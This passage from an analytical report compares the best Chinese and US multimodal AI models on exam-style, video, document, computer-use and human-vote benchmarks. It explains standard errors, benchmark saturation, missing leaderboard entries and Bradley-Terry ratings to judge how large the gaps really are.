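| MathVision with Python | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, 97.8% | Claude Fable 5, 98.6% | 0.8 |
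| CharXiv | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, 84.8% | Claude Fable 5, 88.9% | 4.1 |
| CharXiv with Python | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, 91.3% | Claude Fable 5, 93.5% | 2.2 |

The US leads in every row, though not always with the same company. The gap is largest on charts, but the US lead there depends entirely on Anthropic. K3 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on CharXiv, both with and without Python.

Vals AI reports an MMMU-Pro score for K3 that is almost 7 points higher than the one in Moonshot's table. Vals AI used four options per question, while Moonshot followed the official protocol, which averages the ten-option and in-picture versions of the test. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) also uses this average. The easier four-option format probably explains most of the difference.

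Scores from different versions of a test shouldn't be compared. Comparing K3's score from Vals AI with Fable 5's 81.2% from Moonshot's table would put the Chinese model 7 points ahead, although Fable 5 is ahead of K3 on Vals AI's list.

Labs in both countries have released stronger models since then, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis puts at 89% on MMMU-Pro, and K3.1 Pro, released on 24 October. IT之家's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 正式发布* gives launch results for K3.1 Pro in areas such as coding, 3D design and finance, but none for these three tests. Vals AI's list also has no ByteDance model. The current gap could therefore be somewhat larger or smaller than the table suggests.

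### Telling a gap from chance

The standard error estimates how much a score typically varies because of luck in which questions a test includes. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Vals AI says its test has about 1,700 questions, and its published percentages are consistent with a total of 1,730. If the total is 1,730, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 1,568 correctly and Kimi K3 answered 1,525, a difference of 43. The standard error is 0.70 percentage points for Fable 5.1's score and 0.78 for K3's.

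If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the gap would combine both:

standard error of the gap = √(0.70² + 0.78²) = 1.05 points

The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, runs from 0.4 to 4.5 points. Zero lies just outside it, so chance is unlikely to explain the US lead, but the true gap could be less than half a point.

Both models took the same test, and strong models tend to fail on the same hard or faulty questions. Comparing them question by question takes this overlap into account. Vals AI's leaderboard doesn't show which questions each model missed, so suppose that both missed the same 100.

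| | K3 right | K3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5.1 right** | 1,463 | 105 |
| **Fable 5.1 wrong** | 62 | 100 |

The 1,563 questions on which the models had the same result don't affect the gap. It comes entirely from the other 167, of which Fable 5.1 won 105 and K3 won 62. With b for the first number and c for the second, the standard error is:

standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 0.74 points

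The 95% interval narrows to 1.0 to 3.9 points, with the same scores and number of questions. The improvement depends on how many mistakes the models share. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share only about 19 mistakes, and the standard error would return to 1.05. When evaluators publish each model's answer to every question, others can do this calculation properly.

The same approach casts doubt on some of Moonshot's smaller gaps. MMMU-Pro's 3,460 items are two versions of the same 1,730 questions, so they aren't all independent. With 1,730 questions and no question-by-question results, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.4-point lead is about −1.1 to 3.9 points, so a small Chinese lead is possible. Fable 5's 3.1-point lead with Python has an interval of 0.7 to 5.5 points and is harder to explain by chance.

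The number of questions needed to distinguish a gap from zero depends on the size of the gap. Without question-by-question results, the 1.5-point gap on MathVision would require about 1,600 questions, but the 4.1-point gap on CharXiv would require only about 520.

These intervals assume that the evaluator chose both models before seeing their scores. Picking each country's best model from a leaderboard favours models that scored well partly by luck, and this effect tends to be larger for a country with more entries. Only 11 of the 93 entries on Vals AI's list are Chinese, and most of the others are American, so the measured US lead may be slightly too large.

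### Saturation

Vals AI no longer runs MMMU-Pro on new models because the test is saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to separate them. The top 20 entries are within 4.2 points of each other. Ten US entries rank above K3, but the highest leads it by only 2.5 points. The leading models have also passed the 88.6% that the best human experts scored on the original MMMU.

The percentage-point gap between two models' scores shrinks near the top of the scale, even when the difference in ability stays the same. Suppose one model is always 0.5 ahead of another in log-odds. The gap is 12 points when the weaker model scores 50% and the stronger one 62%, but only 2 points when they score 95% and about 97%. A narrowing point gap on an old test is therefore weak evidence that one country is catching up.

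Counting errors gives a better sense of the difference. Fable 5.1's 2.5-point lead over K3 means it made 21% fewer mistakes. On MathVision with Python, Fable 5's 0.8-point lead means about a third fewer mistakes.

However, faulty questions account for a larger share of the remaining mistakes as scores rise. Yue and colleagues attributed 2% of the GPT-4V errors they examined to the answer key, equivalent to just under 1% of all questions. If the same share of MMMU-Pro questions is faulty, they could account for about a tenth of Fable 5.1's misses. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three of the 150 errors examined.

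Stricter marking can make differences between models visible again. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models describe 1,038 crowded images, including forms, charts, street scenes and screenshots. The team, from Johns Hopkins, Tsinghua and the Chinese AI developer StepFun, presented the test at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

A judge model checks each description against about ten facts. Around four of them are essential, and a description that gets any of these wrong scores zero for the image. Otherwise, its score is the share of the remaining facts it gets right. Occasional errors on essential facts therefore lower a model's score sharply. A model that gets each essential fact right 90% of the time would get all four right on only about 66% of images, if its errors were independent.

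| Model | MMMU-Pro at Vals AI | Score from Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (US) | 88.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (US) | 88.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 88.3% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 (China) | 86.3% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (China) | 84.2% | 62.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Kimi K2.6 grows from 1.9 points to 17.3 on the stricter test. But Qwen 3.6 Plus, also a Chinese model, trails GPT-5.5 by 4 points on MMMU-Pro and leads it by 7 on the stricter test. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, which is missing from Vals AI's list, had the highest score of all 25 models, at 70.1%. Its 0.2-point lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash is effectively a tie, since each score has a standard error of up to 1.4 points.

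Wei and colleagues also report a gap of more than 8 points between the best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and the best closed one, Seed-2.0-Lite. Both models are Chinese, so this gap doesn't measure the difference between Chinese and US models.

The way the team built the test may have favored some companies' models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and ByteDance's Seed-1.8 wrote the reference descriptions, and the team discarded images when their descriptions conflicted. Gemini 3 Pro then drafted the list of facts. Google and ByteDance models scored highest, although OpenAI's did not. However, people checked the references, and replacing the judge with GPT-5.5 did not change the ranking of three test models.

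Screenshots of apps and websites were the hardest of the seven image categories for 15 of the 25 models. Seed-2.0-Lite scored 79.2% on natural scenes but 59.1% on screenshots, where GPT-5.4 scored 62.6%.

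## Tests of video, documents and computer use

The best Chinese and US models usually score within about 6 points of each other in direct comparisons on video, documents and computer use. US models lead on computer use and on the hardest video tests below, while Chinese models lead on most document tests and on long videos. These scores depend heavily on how evaluators run the tests, and a leaderboard that leaves out strong models can put the wrong country ahead.

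### Video

For *Video-MME*, Fu, Dai and colleagues (2024) collected 900 YouTube videos, from 11 seconds to an hour long, and wrote three four-option questions about each. In one question, a model has to find a departure date by combining a date on the screen with a place name in the narration and then counting days.

*Video-MMMU* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can learn from a lecture. It has three questions for each of 300 university-level videos, which average about eight minutes. The first question is about a detail in the video, the second checks whether the model understood the lesson, and the third requires it to apply the lesson to a new problem. For example, one video calculates a trajectory time for a 25-degree angle, and its second question changes the angle to 30 degrees. Senior undergraduates scored 74.4% overall.

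In science, engineering, medicine and business, the third question about each Video-MMMU video comes from MMMU or MMMU-Pro. A good Video-MMMU score therefore partly reflects abilities that those image tests already measure.

Evaluators don't always give every model the same number of video frames. In the first Video-MME tests, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max got four frames per video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got one frame per second, or one every two seconds for the longest videos. Those videos averaged 41 minutes, so Qwen-VL-Max got about one frame for every ten minutes. Gemini led by 75.0% to 51.3%, but these scores don't show how much of the 23.7-point gap came from Qwen-VL-Max getting fewer frames.

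Subtitles made the comparison even less equal. Fu and colleagues gave Gemini all the subtitles but gave most models only those that matched their sampled frames, so Qwen-VL-Max got four. Gemini's score rose to 81.3%, Qwen-VL-Max's stayed at about 51%, and the gap grew to 30.1 points. Subtitles helped Gemini much more on long videos (10.0 points) than on short ones (2.8 points).

Epoch AI's main figure for *Video-MME* is accuracy without subtitles, but Moonshot reports scores with subtitles, so the two aren't comparable.

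*Video-MME-v2* (Video-MME Team, 2026) is a harder successor with 800 mostly recent videos and eight options per question. Its questions come in groups of four. In some groups, the questions test the same skill in different ways, and the score is the square of the share answered correctly, so three right answers out of four earn 56%. In other groups, the questions follow a chain of reasoning, and a model gets no credit for anything after its first mistake. Human experts scored 90.7, while the best model scored 49.4.

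The first six rows of this table come from *Kimi K2.5*, and the last two from the Video-MME Team's own tests.

| Test | Best Chinese model | Best US model | Leader and gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME with subtitles | Kimi K2.5, 87.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 88.4 | US, 1.0 |
| Video-MMMU | Kimi K2.5, 86.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 87.6 | US, 1.0 |
| MMVU (expert-level video questions) | Kimi K2.5, 80.4 | GPT-5.2, 80.8 | US, 0.4 |
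| MotionBench (fine movements) | Kimi K2.5, 70.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 70.3 | China, 0.1 |
| LongVideoBench | Kimi K2.5, 79.8 | Gemini 3 Pro, 77.7 | China, 2.1 |
| LVBench (long videos) | Kimi K2.5, 75.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, 73.5 | China, 2.4 |
| Video-MME-v2 with subtitles or sound | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, 43.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 49.4 | US, 6.1 |
| Video-MME-v2, frames only | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, 35.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 38.2 | US, 3.0 |

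Chance could easily explain the 1.0-point gaps on Video-MME, which has 2,700 questions, and Video-MMMU, which has 900. Kimi K2.5's clearest leads are on long videos, for which Moonshot gave it more than 2,000 frames. Moonshot itself ran Gemini 3 Pro on both long-video tests, so an independent run would be useful.

The 6.1-point US lead on Video-MME-v2 is more substantial. The Video-MME Team used Gemini 3 Pro to find and remove questions that a model could answer without the video. If this had any effect, it should have made the test harder for Gemini. But the lead shrinks by half when the models get only frames. In the version with the 6.1-point lead, Gemini also received the original sound, so part of its advantage comes from speech and audio.

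The lead also belongs to a single model. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored higher than Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash (42.5) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (37.0). GPT-5 was at a disadvantage because it received 50 frames per video, while Doubao received one frame per second.

Giving a model more video frames can change its score by more than the gap between Chinese and US models. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model rose from 30.6 to 39.1 on Video-MME-v2 with 512 frames instead of 64, while a smaller Qwen3.5 model fell from 26.7 to 25.1 with the same increase.

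*DataVista* (2026), a test of videos that present data, avoids this problem in its main comparison by giving every model the same 50 frames. This fairly compares how well models understand identical input, but it removes the advantage of a model that can process thousands of frames, which would matter to a customer with hour-long recordings.

Alibaba has since reported a higher Chinese score of 90.4 on Video-MME with subtitles for Qwen3.8-Max, according to Tabbit's *Qwen official release notes and complete performance results*. This is 2.0 points above Gemini 3 Pro, but Alibaba launched its model on 3 August (Alibaba, 2026), about nine months after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the difference doesn't measure the current gap between Chinese and US models.

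### Documents

Document tests check whether a model can turn a page into usable text or answer questions about it. In OmniDocBench, a model gets an image of a page from a source such as an academic paper, textbook or newspaper, and has to reproduce the page's text, tables and formulas in the right order.

For ordinary text, the scoring program counts how many characters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the correct text:

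normalised edit distance = number of edits / length of the longer text

A distance of 0 means a perfect copy. Suppose an invoice contains "Total: $1,250" and the model writes "Total: $1,260". One of the 13 characters is wrong, so the distance is 0.08 and the model gets 92% of the credit, even though the amount is wrong. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the numbers are correct.

Tables need another method, because a model can copy every word but put some in the wrong cells. The program represents the model's table and the correct table as trees of rows and cells, then counts the changes needed to make them match. For formulas, it renders both versions as images and compares the symbols. It also checks the order of the text blocks, which catches a model that reads straight across a two-column page.

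In OmniDocBench version 1.5, the overall score is the average of the text, table and formula scores. A model with a text edit distance of 0.05 (a text score of 95), 88 for tables and 90 for formulas would get (95 + 88 + 90) / 3 = 91. Some developers instead report one minus a single edit distance for the whole page, so two OmniDocBench scores are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

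On OmniDocBench 1.5, *Kimi K2.5* lists 88.8 for Moonshot's model, 88.5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 87.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K3 had a similarly small lead over Claude Fable 5 in July. Alibaba then reported 92.1 for Qwen3.8-Max, according to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max*. Chinese models have therefore matched or slightly outscored US ones on this test, at least in Chinese developers' own tables.

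Training may contribute to this lead. Moonshot trained K2.5 to read text with a reward based on normalised edit distance, which is nearly the same measure that OmniDocBench uses. This is a legitimate way to improve text recognition, but it may raise the benchmark score more than it helps someone who mainly needs the totals to be right.

K2.5's largest lead on documents is much less convincing. The model scored 92.6 on the infographics test InfoVQA, compared with 84.0 for GPT-5.2, the best US result in Moonshot's table. As on MMMU-Pro, missing answers may have lowered GPT-5.2's score, perhaps by enough to explain the whole 8.6-point gap.

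The US is slightly ahead on MortgageTax, an independent test run by Vals AI. Models must find details such as the year and parcel number in tax certificates and calculate the amount due for a year. Stanford HAI reports scores of 69.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 66.5% for Kimi K2.5, the only Chinese model in the top 15. The test has 1,258 documents, so the 2.9-point gap could be due to chance.

### Computer use

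OSWorld tests whether a model can complete tasks on a real desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet, changing a setting or moving information between programs. Each of its 369 tasks begins with the computer in a prepared state. When the model stops, a script written for that task checks the result. For example, if the task is to change a column in a spreadsheet, the script compares the saved file with the correct version.

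OSWorld's scoring script doesn't check how the model completed a task. A model can pass some tasks by typing commands instead of clicking through menus, so a high score doesn't prove that the model is good at using a mouse. A model that does nearly everything right but doesn't save the file can get no credit.

The scripts can also be wrong. OSWorld-Verified, the current version, fixed more than 300 faults in July 2025, according to gentic.news' *Qwen3-VL-235B*. Stanford HAI put the best model within 6 points of the human score of about 72% of tasks completed, but that score comes from the version before the repairs.

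ScreenSpot-Pro tests one part of computer use, finding where to click. The model gets a high-resolution screenshot of professional software and an instruction, and returns the point where it would click. The answer is correct if the point lies inside a box drawn around the right button or icon. An icon 32 pixels wide takes up less than 1% of the width of a 4K screen, and a click 20 pixels to the side of its centre misses. If a company's service shrinks the screenshot to a quarter of its width, the icon is 8 pixels wide when the model processes it.

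According to *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL outperformed both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on ScreenSpot-Pro and on AndroidWorld, which tests phone use. This comparison predates Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't establish which model leads now.

Finishing a task takes more than accurate clicking. In Moonshot's table, Qwen3-VL completed 38.1% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 63.3% for Kimi K2.5 and 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. With additional agent software, Qwen3-VL reached 66.7%, according to gentic.news. That difference of almost 29 points is far larger than Claude's 3-point lead over K2.5.

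The US lead is about 11 tasks. Because the test has so few tasks, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −4 to 10 points. On WebArena, which has 812 website tasks and also checks the final state, Claude Opus 4.5 led K2.5 by 63.4% to 58.9%. The 95% interval for that lead just includes zero. A US model led on both tests, so a small real lead is likely, although Moonshot itself ran Claude on WebArena.

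In August, Alibaba reported a score of 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified for Qwen3.8-Max, 22.8 points higher than K2.5's score from early 2026. This is much better evidence of how fast Chinese models improved than of a Chinese lead. The score is almost 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5's, but Opus 4.5 was about nine months old by then.

### Are Chinese models level on documents and behind on screens?

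Huxiu's *别再问追没追上* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology news site, argued in June that the gap depends on the type of task. It put Chinese models close to US ones at reading text and documents, but described them as prone to getting stuck in loops and misclicking during multi-step on-screen tasks.

The analysis relies mainly on downloads and user reports, and uses benchmarks only as supporting evidence. Its main example for documents is a Reddit user's test on 1,000 files, in which two Qwen2.5-VL models extracted about 75% of the information correctly, close to GPT-4o's result. All of those models were at least a year old by June 2026, so the test is weak evidence about the best models at that date.

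The table compares leading models from around early 2026.

| Test | Best Chinese model | Best US model | Leader and gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | Kimi K2.5, 88.8 | Gemini 3 Pro, 88.5 | China, 0.3 |
| OCRBench (text in images) | Kimi K2.5, 92.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 90.3 | China, 2.0 |
| MortgageTax | Kimi K2.5, 66.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 69.4 | US, 2.9 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Kimi K2.5, 63.3 | Claude Opus 4.5, 66.3 | US, 3.0 |
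| WebArena | Kimi K2.5, 58.9 | Claude Opus 4.5, 63.4 | US, 4.5 |

The claim about documents is well supported. Chinese models lead in two of the three comparisons, and all three gaps are small. The tests mostly measure copying text and finding facts, so they are stronger evidence of parity on those tasks than on long reports that require judgement.

The evidence for the claim about screens is weaker. US models lead on both tests, but the gap is too small to suggest that Chinese models are unusable for this work. Qwen3-VL's result on ScreenSpot-Pro also makes it doubtful that Chinese models in general are bad at choosing where to click.

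Still, users may have a problem that these tests mostly miss. The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, while the analysis is partly about agents that work for hours. A model that rarely gets stuck in the first two minutes could still get stuck often over several hours.

Some of the failures may also come from the software around the model. Huxiu describes a developer's report that a program for running Qwen3 shortened the number 50306 to 503 when passing on an instruction. If a screen coordinate were shortened the same way, the click would land in the wrong place, and the user would probably blame the model.

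Huxiu published its analysis two months before Qwen3.8-Max came out. If independent tests confirm Alibaba's OSWorld score, Huxiu's description of Chinese models on short desktop tasks was out of date by August.

### How missing models created a false Chinese lead

Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026 gave an incorrect ranking of models on Video-MMMU, based on the test's public leaderboard. Its chart put Keye-VL-1.5-8B, a small model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, first at 66.0% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet second at 65.8%. Stanford HAI also wrote, incorrectly, that no model had reached the human score of 74.4% as of 2025.

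Seeing Keye and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the lead should have raised suspicion. Keye has about eight billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) presents Keye as particularly strong on video, and it may well be good for its size, but it was unlikely to be the best model in the world. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Hu and colleagues had given it only 20 frames per video.

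A copy of the Video-MMMU leaderboard lists three US models above Keye: GPT-5 at 84.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.6% and OpenAI's o3 at 83.3%. All three beat the human score by about 9 points or more. Their entries have overall scores but no results for the three types of question. Stanford HAI may have left them out for that reason, or it may have used the leaderboard before its maintainers added them.

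The AI Index chart also omits two strong Chinese models, ByteDance's Seed 1.5-VL and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Wizwand's *Video Reasoning on MMMU Video* lists them at 81.4% and 80.0%, in results dated November 2025. The leaderboard's maintainers ask people to email them new results, so a strong model can be absent because nobody sent its score.

The gap changes with each group of models that the comparison includes.

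| Models included | Best Chinese model | Best US model | Leader and gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the AI Index chart | Keye-VL-1.5-8B, 66.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65.8 | China, 0.2 |
| The chart plus the three US models | Keye-VL-1.5-8B, 66.0 | GPT-5, 84.6 | US, 18.6 |
| The missing Chinese models as well | Seed 1.5-VL, 81.4 | GPT-5, 84.6 | US, 3.2 |
| Leading models in early 2026 | Kimi K2.5, 86.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 87.6 | US, 1.0 |

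The chart's 0.2-point gap happens to be close to the actual 1.0-point gap in early 2026, but the chart puts China ahead instead of the US and shows both countries' scores about 20 points too low. Correcting only the US score would have been worse, because the chart would then have shown a US lead of about 20 points. Missing models don't always lower both countries' scores equally, and a reader can't tell from the remaining scores which country's score is lowered more.

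The early 2026 Video-MMMU scores for Gemini 3 Pro (87.6%) and GPT-5.2 (85.9%) were already public, as they lack the asterisk that Moonshot put on scores it had to produce itself. By May 2026, LLM Stats listed 22 models on the test, and their average of 77.9% was above the human score.

Video-MME-v2 also showed that Keye wasn't near the frontier. With subtitles, Keye scored 14.1 and GPT-5 scored 37.0, even though Keye got 64 frames and GPT-5 got only 50.

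LLM Stats' *Video-MME* leaderboard has a similar omission. It ranked Kimi K2.5 first at 87.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro second at 84.8%, which made China appear 2.6 points ahead. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the top three, even though Moonshot's own table gives it 88.4%, which would put the US ahead by one point.

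## Human votes on image understanding and on generated images and video

Arena and similar websites use human votes to rate models on requests that have no answer key, such as explaining a holiday photo or designing a poster for a jazz night. In early 2026, the best US model won about 53% to 55% of votes against the best Chinese one on image understanding. The US lead is much larger in image generation, where the best US model wins about two-thirds of votes. The two countries are now nearly level on video, though China had a clear lead in May 2026.

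### How votes become ratings

On the Vision Arena, Arena's leaderboard for image understanding, a user uploads a picture and asks a question about it. Two randomly chosen models answer, and the user picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. According to *VisionArena* (2025), each conversation could include only one image. Users without a picture could choose a preset one but still had to write their own question.

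Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on d, A's rating minus B's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the ratings are equal, d is 0 and each model has a 50% chance of winning. A program fits the ratings by searching for the values that make the actual votes most likely.

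Bradley-Terry can compare two models even if voters never compared them directly. Suppose X wins 60% of its votes against Y, which is odds of 1.5, and Y wins 60% against Z. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, so X should beat Z with odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time. This prediction can be wrong if, for example, Z is unusually good at the kind of question that X handles badly, because a single rating can't represent such strengths and weaknesses.

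Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026 gave ratings of 1,503 for the top US model on Arena's text leaderboard and 1,464 for the top Chinese one. The difference is 39 points, so the US model's chance of winning a vote is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.799) = 55.6%

This share excludes ties. About 300 direct votes between the two models would be enough to distinguish 55.6% from an even split.

The rating gap doesn't show where the lead comes from. A model could win 55.6% of votes by being slightly better at everything, or by giving a clearly better answer to one prompt in nine while voters chose at random on the rest.

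### Why "2.7%" doesn't measure the gap

The AI Index's 2.7% is the 39-point difference divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. But the zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 to every rating without changing any prediction, because the formula uses only differences. The US model would still win 55.6% of votes, but its lead would be 39 / 2,464, or 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 from the original ratings would make the lead 8.4%.

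Celsius temperatures have the same problem. A day at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as one at 10, because the zero point is a convention.

The level of the ratings also shifts in practice. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, rated GPT-4o at 1,226 when launching its image leaderboard in June 2024. *Vision Arena* (2025), from LMArena (Arena's name at the time), rated the same version of GPT-4o at 1,156 in October 2025, after the competitors and votes had changed.

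Arena itself makes the percentage mistake on its leaderboard for videos made from a starting image. On 1 December, Arena (2026) said MiniMax H3, with 1,495 points, reached 99% of the leader's 1,510. By that measure, the model in 15th place, with 1,410 points, reaches 93%, even though it would lose about 64% of votes against the leader.

### Image understanding

Models in the Vision Arena only answer questions about pictures, though the AI Index described it as a test of image generation. In September 2025, after Google's image generator Nano Banana had brought a surge of traffic, Arena found that some visitors had made the same mistake and asked these models for new images. It removed those requests from its Vision Arena data.

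The table follows the leaderboard through early 2026. The ± figures are 95% intervals, and the intervals for the lead assume the two models' errors are independent.

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Votes involving the Chinese model | US lead in points | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Gemini 3 Pro, 1,289 ± 9 | Kimi K2.5, 1,251 ± 13 | 2,979 | 38 ± 16 | 55.4% |
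| 15 February | Gemini 3 Pro, 1,287 ± 9 | Dola-Seed-2.0, 1,267 ± 16 | 1,491 | 20 ± 18 | 52.9% |
| 20 February | Gemini 3 Pro, 1,288 ± 8 | Dola-Seed-2.0, 1,263 ± 16 | 1,571 | 25 ± 18 | 53.6% |
| 13 March | Gemini 3 Pro, 1,288 ± 8 | Dola-Seed-2.0, 1,254 ± 12 | 3,076 | 34 ± 14 | 54.9% |

China seemed to close almost half of the gap in nine days and then lose most of the gain within a month. Nearly all of this movement came from one new model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0. On 6 February, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 was the highest-rated Chinese model (Arena, 2026). Arena added Dola-Seed-2.0 on 15 February with fewer than 1,500 votes, and it still had fewer than 1,600 at the 20 February update. By 13 March, it had twice as many votes and its rating had dropped by 13 points.

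Without the ByteDance model, the US lead on the four dates would have been 38, 39, 38 and 43 points. If a rating behaves roughly like an average over votes, the votes after 15 February alone would put Dola-Seed-2.0 at about 1,242, close to Kimi K2.5's 1,245.

The intervals for all four leads overlap, so the gap may have stayed the same across the snapshots. A new model with few votes is most likely to become its country's leader when chance inflates its early rating, which then tends to fall as more votes come in.

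Tencent's Hunyuan Vision 1.5 also lost ground as more votes came in. It joined LMArena's leaderboard on 6 October 2025 with just under 2,000 votes and a score of 1,200 ± 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,241 ± 8, a US lead of 41 points, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL had 1,197. By March, Hunyuan was 72 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen3-VL was 31 behind. Based on the later votes, Alibaba probably already had the best Chinese model in October, and the US lead was probably closer to 31 points than 41.

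The newest ratings come from a copy of the leaderboard dated 10 April, published by the Chinese AI site AITNT News (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had taken first place with 1,315 ± 14, and Dola-Seed-2.0 was still the highest-rated Chinese model with 1,279 ± 10. The US lead was 36 ± 17 points, which corresponds to winning 55.2% of votes between the two models.

The April ratings aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they seem to have been calculated differently. Gemini 3 Pro was 405 points above the lowest-rated model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Vision, in March and 493 points above it in April. If the whole scale was stretched in that proportion, April's 36 points equal about 30 on the March scale.

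Arena has since added much stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Max. But by 26 October, it hadn't added Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro to the Vision Arena. K3 was the best Chinese model on the exam-style tests, so the votes can't yet confirm or contradict the small US lead on those tests.

### Generated images

OpenAI has a large lead in creating images from text. In late summer 2026, Arena rated OpenAI's best image generator at 1,382 ± 4, ByteDance's at 1,258 ± 5 and Alibaba's at 1,255 ± 7. With a lead of 124 points, OpenAI's model would win 67% of votes against ByteDance's. That lead is more than three times the largest US lead over a Chinese model in the Vision Arena table, so confusing the two leaderboards would badly understate the gap in image generation.

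The US lead extends beyond OpenAI. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced that the company had taken second place in August. Microsoft's rating of 1,331 was 73 points above ByteDance's, and generators from SpaceXAI, Reve and Meta also ranked above the best Chinese one.

A second set of votes, from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, puts OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, released in September, at 1,195 ± 9 points and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro at 1,088 ± 10. With a lead of 107 points, the US model would be expected to win 65% of votes between the two.

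The two websites' results agree less closely than these gaps suggest, because OpenAI's leading model on Arena was the older GPT Image 2. That model leads Alibaba's best model by 127 points on Arena, but leads Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro by only 83 on Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis tested GPT Image 2 at a higher quality setting, which should have widened its lead there. Different prompts or voters probably explain at least part of the difference.

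The US lead in image generation grew sharply in the spring and then shrank. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) reproduces Arena's February ratings, in which GPT Image 1.5 leads with 1,248 points. None of the top six models was Chinese, so the US lead was at least 82 points. On 3 June, Arena rated GPT Image 2 at 1,384 and had no Chinese model in its top 12, so the US lead was more than 200 points. Arena added ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro in July and Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro in August. OpenAI's rating barely moved over the summer, so Chinese developers narrowed the gap by at least 75 points in about three months.

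Early votes can make US models look stronger than they are, too. In April, Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led by more than 240 points, the largest gap in the leaderboard's history. On 5 May, Arena updated the model's score to cover its full user base. By 3 June, GPT Image 2 was 104 points ahead of second place. A strong new generator from Reve accounted for part of that narrowing, but GPT Image 2 also led Google, in third place, by only 115 points.

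The US also leads in image editing, in which a model changes an existing picture. On Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, OpenAI and Microsoft hold the top five places, with ratings from 1,181 down to 1,122. The best Chinese model is therefore at least 59 points behind the leader and would lose at least 58% of votes against it.

The text-to-image ratings from Arena and Artificial Analysis don't include Seedream 5.5, ByteDance's newest image model. If it is much better than 5.0 Pro, the gap has already narrowed further.

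### Generated video

The lead in video changed hands twice within six months. Arena has separate rankings for creating video from a written description alone and for animating a starting image.

| Task and date in 2026 | Best US developer | Best Chinese developer | Leader and gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video, 6 March | Google, 1,381 ± 16 | Alibaba, 1,347 ± 17 | US, 34 ± 23 |
| Text-to-video, 12 May | Google, 1,372 ± 11 | ByteDance, 1,457 ± 9 | China, 85 ± 14 |
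| Text-to-video, early September | Google, 1,515 ± 15 | Alibaba, 1,494 ± 19 | US, 21 ± 24 |
| Image-to-video, 6 March | xAI, 1,404 ± 6 | Shengshu, 1,353 ± 8 | US, 51 ± 10 |
| Image-to-video, 1 December | Google, 1,510 | Kuaishou, 1,498 | US, 12 |

In early March, Arena ranked seven US models above the best Chinese one for text-to-video and six for image-to-video. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 then overtook them all. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives their first text-to-video ratings as 1,460 and 1,444.

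Seedance's rating lasted, unlike those of the Chinese newcomers on the Vision Arena. On 12 May, Arena still rated ByteDance's model at 1,457, based on more than 22,000 votes. Its 85-point lead over Google's best model means it would win 62% of votes between the two.

Google overtook the Chinese models with its Gemini Omni Flash models, the first of which joined Arena's text-to-video leaderboard in June. By early September, Google's top entry led Alibaba's by 21 points, but they had only 1,777 and 1,167 votes respectively, so chance could explain the gap. Among models with more than 20,000 votes, however, Google's best led ByteDance's by 32 ± 13 points, so the US lead was probably real.

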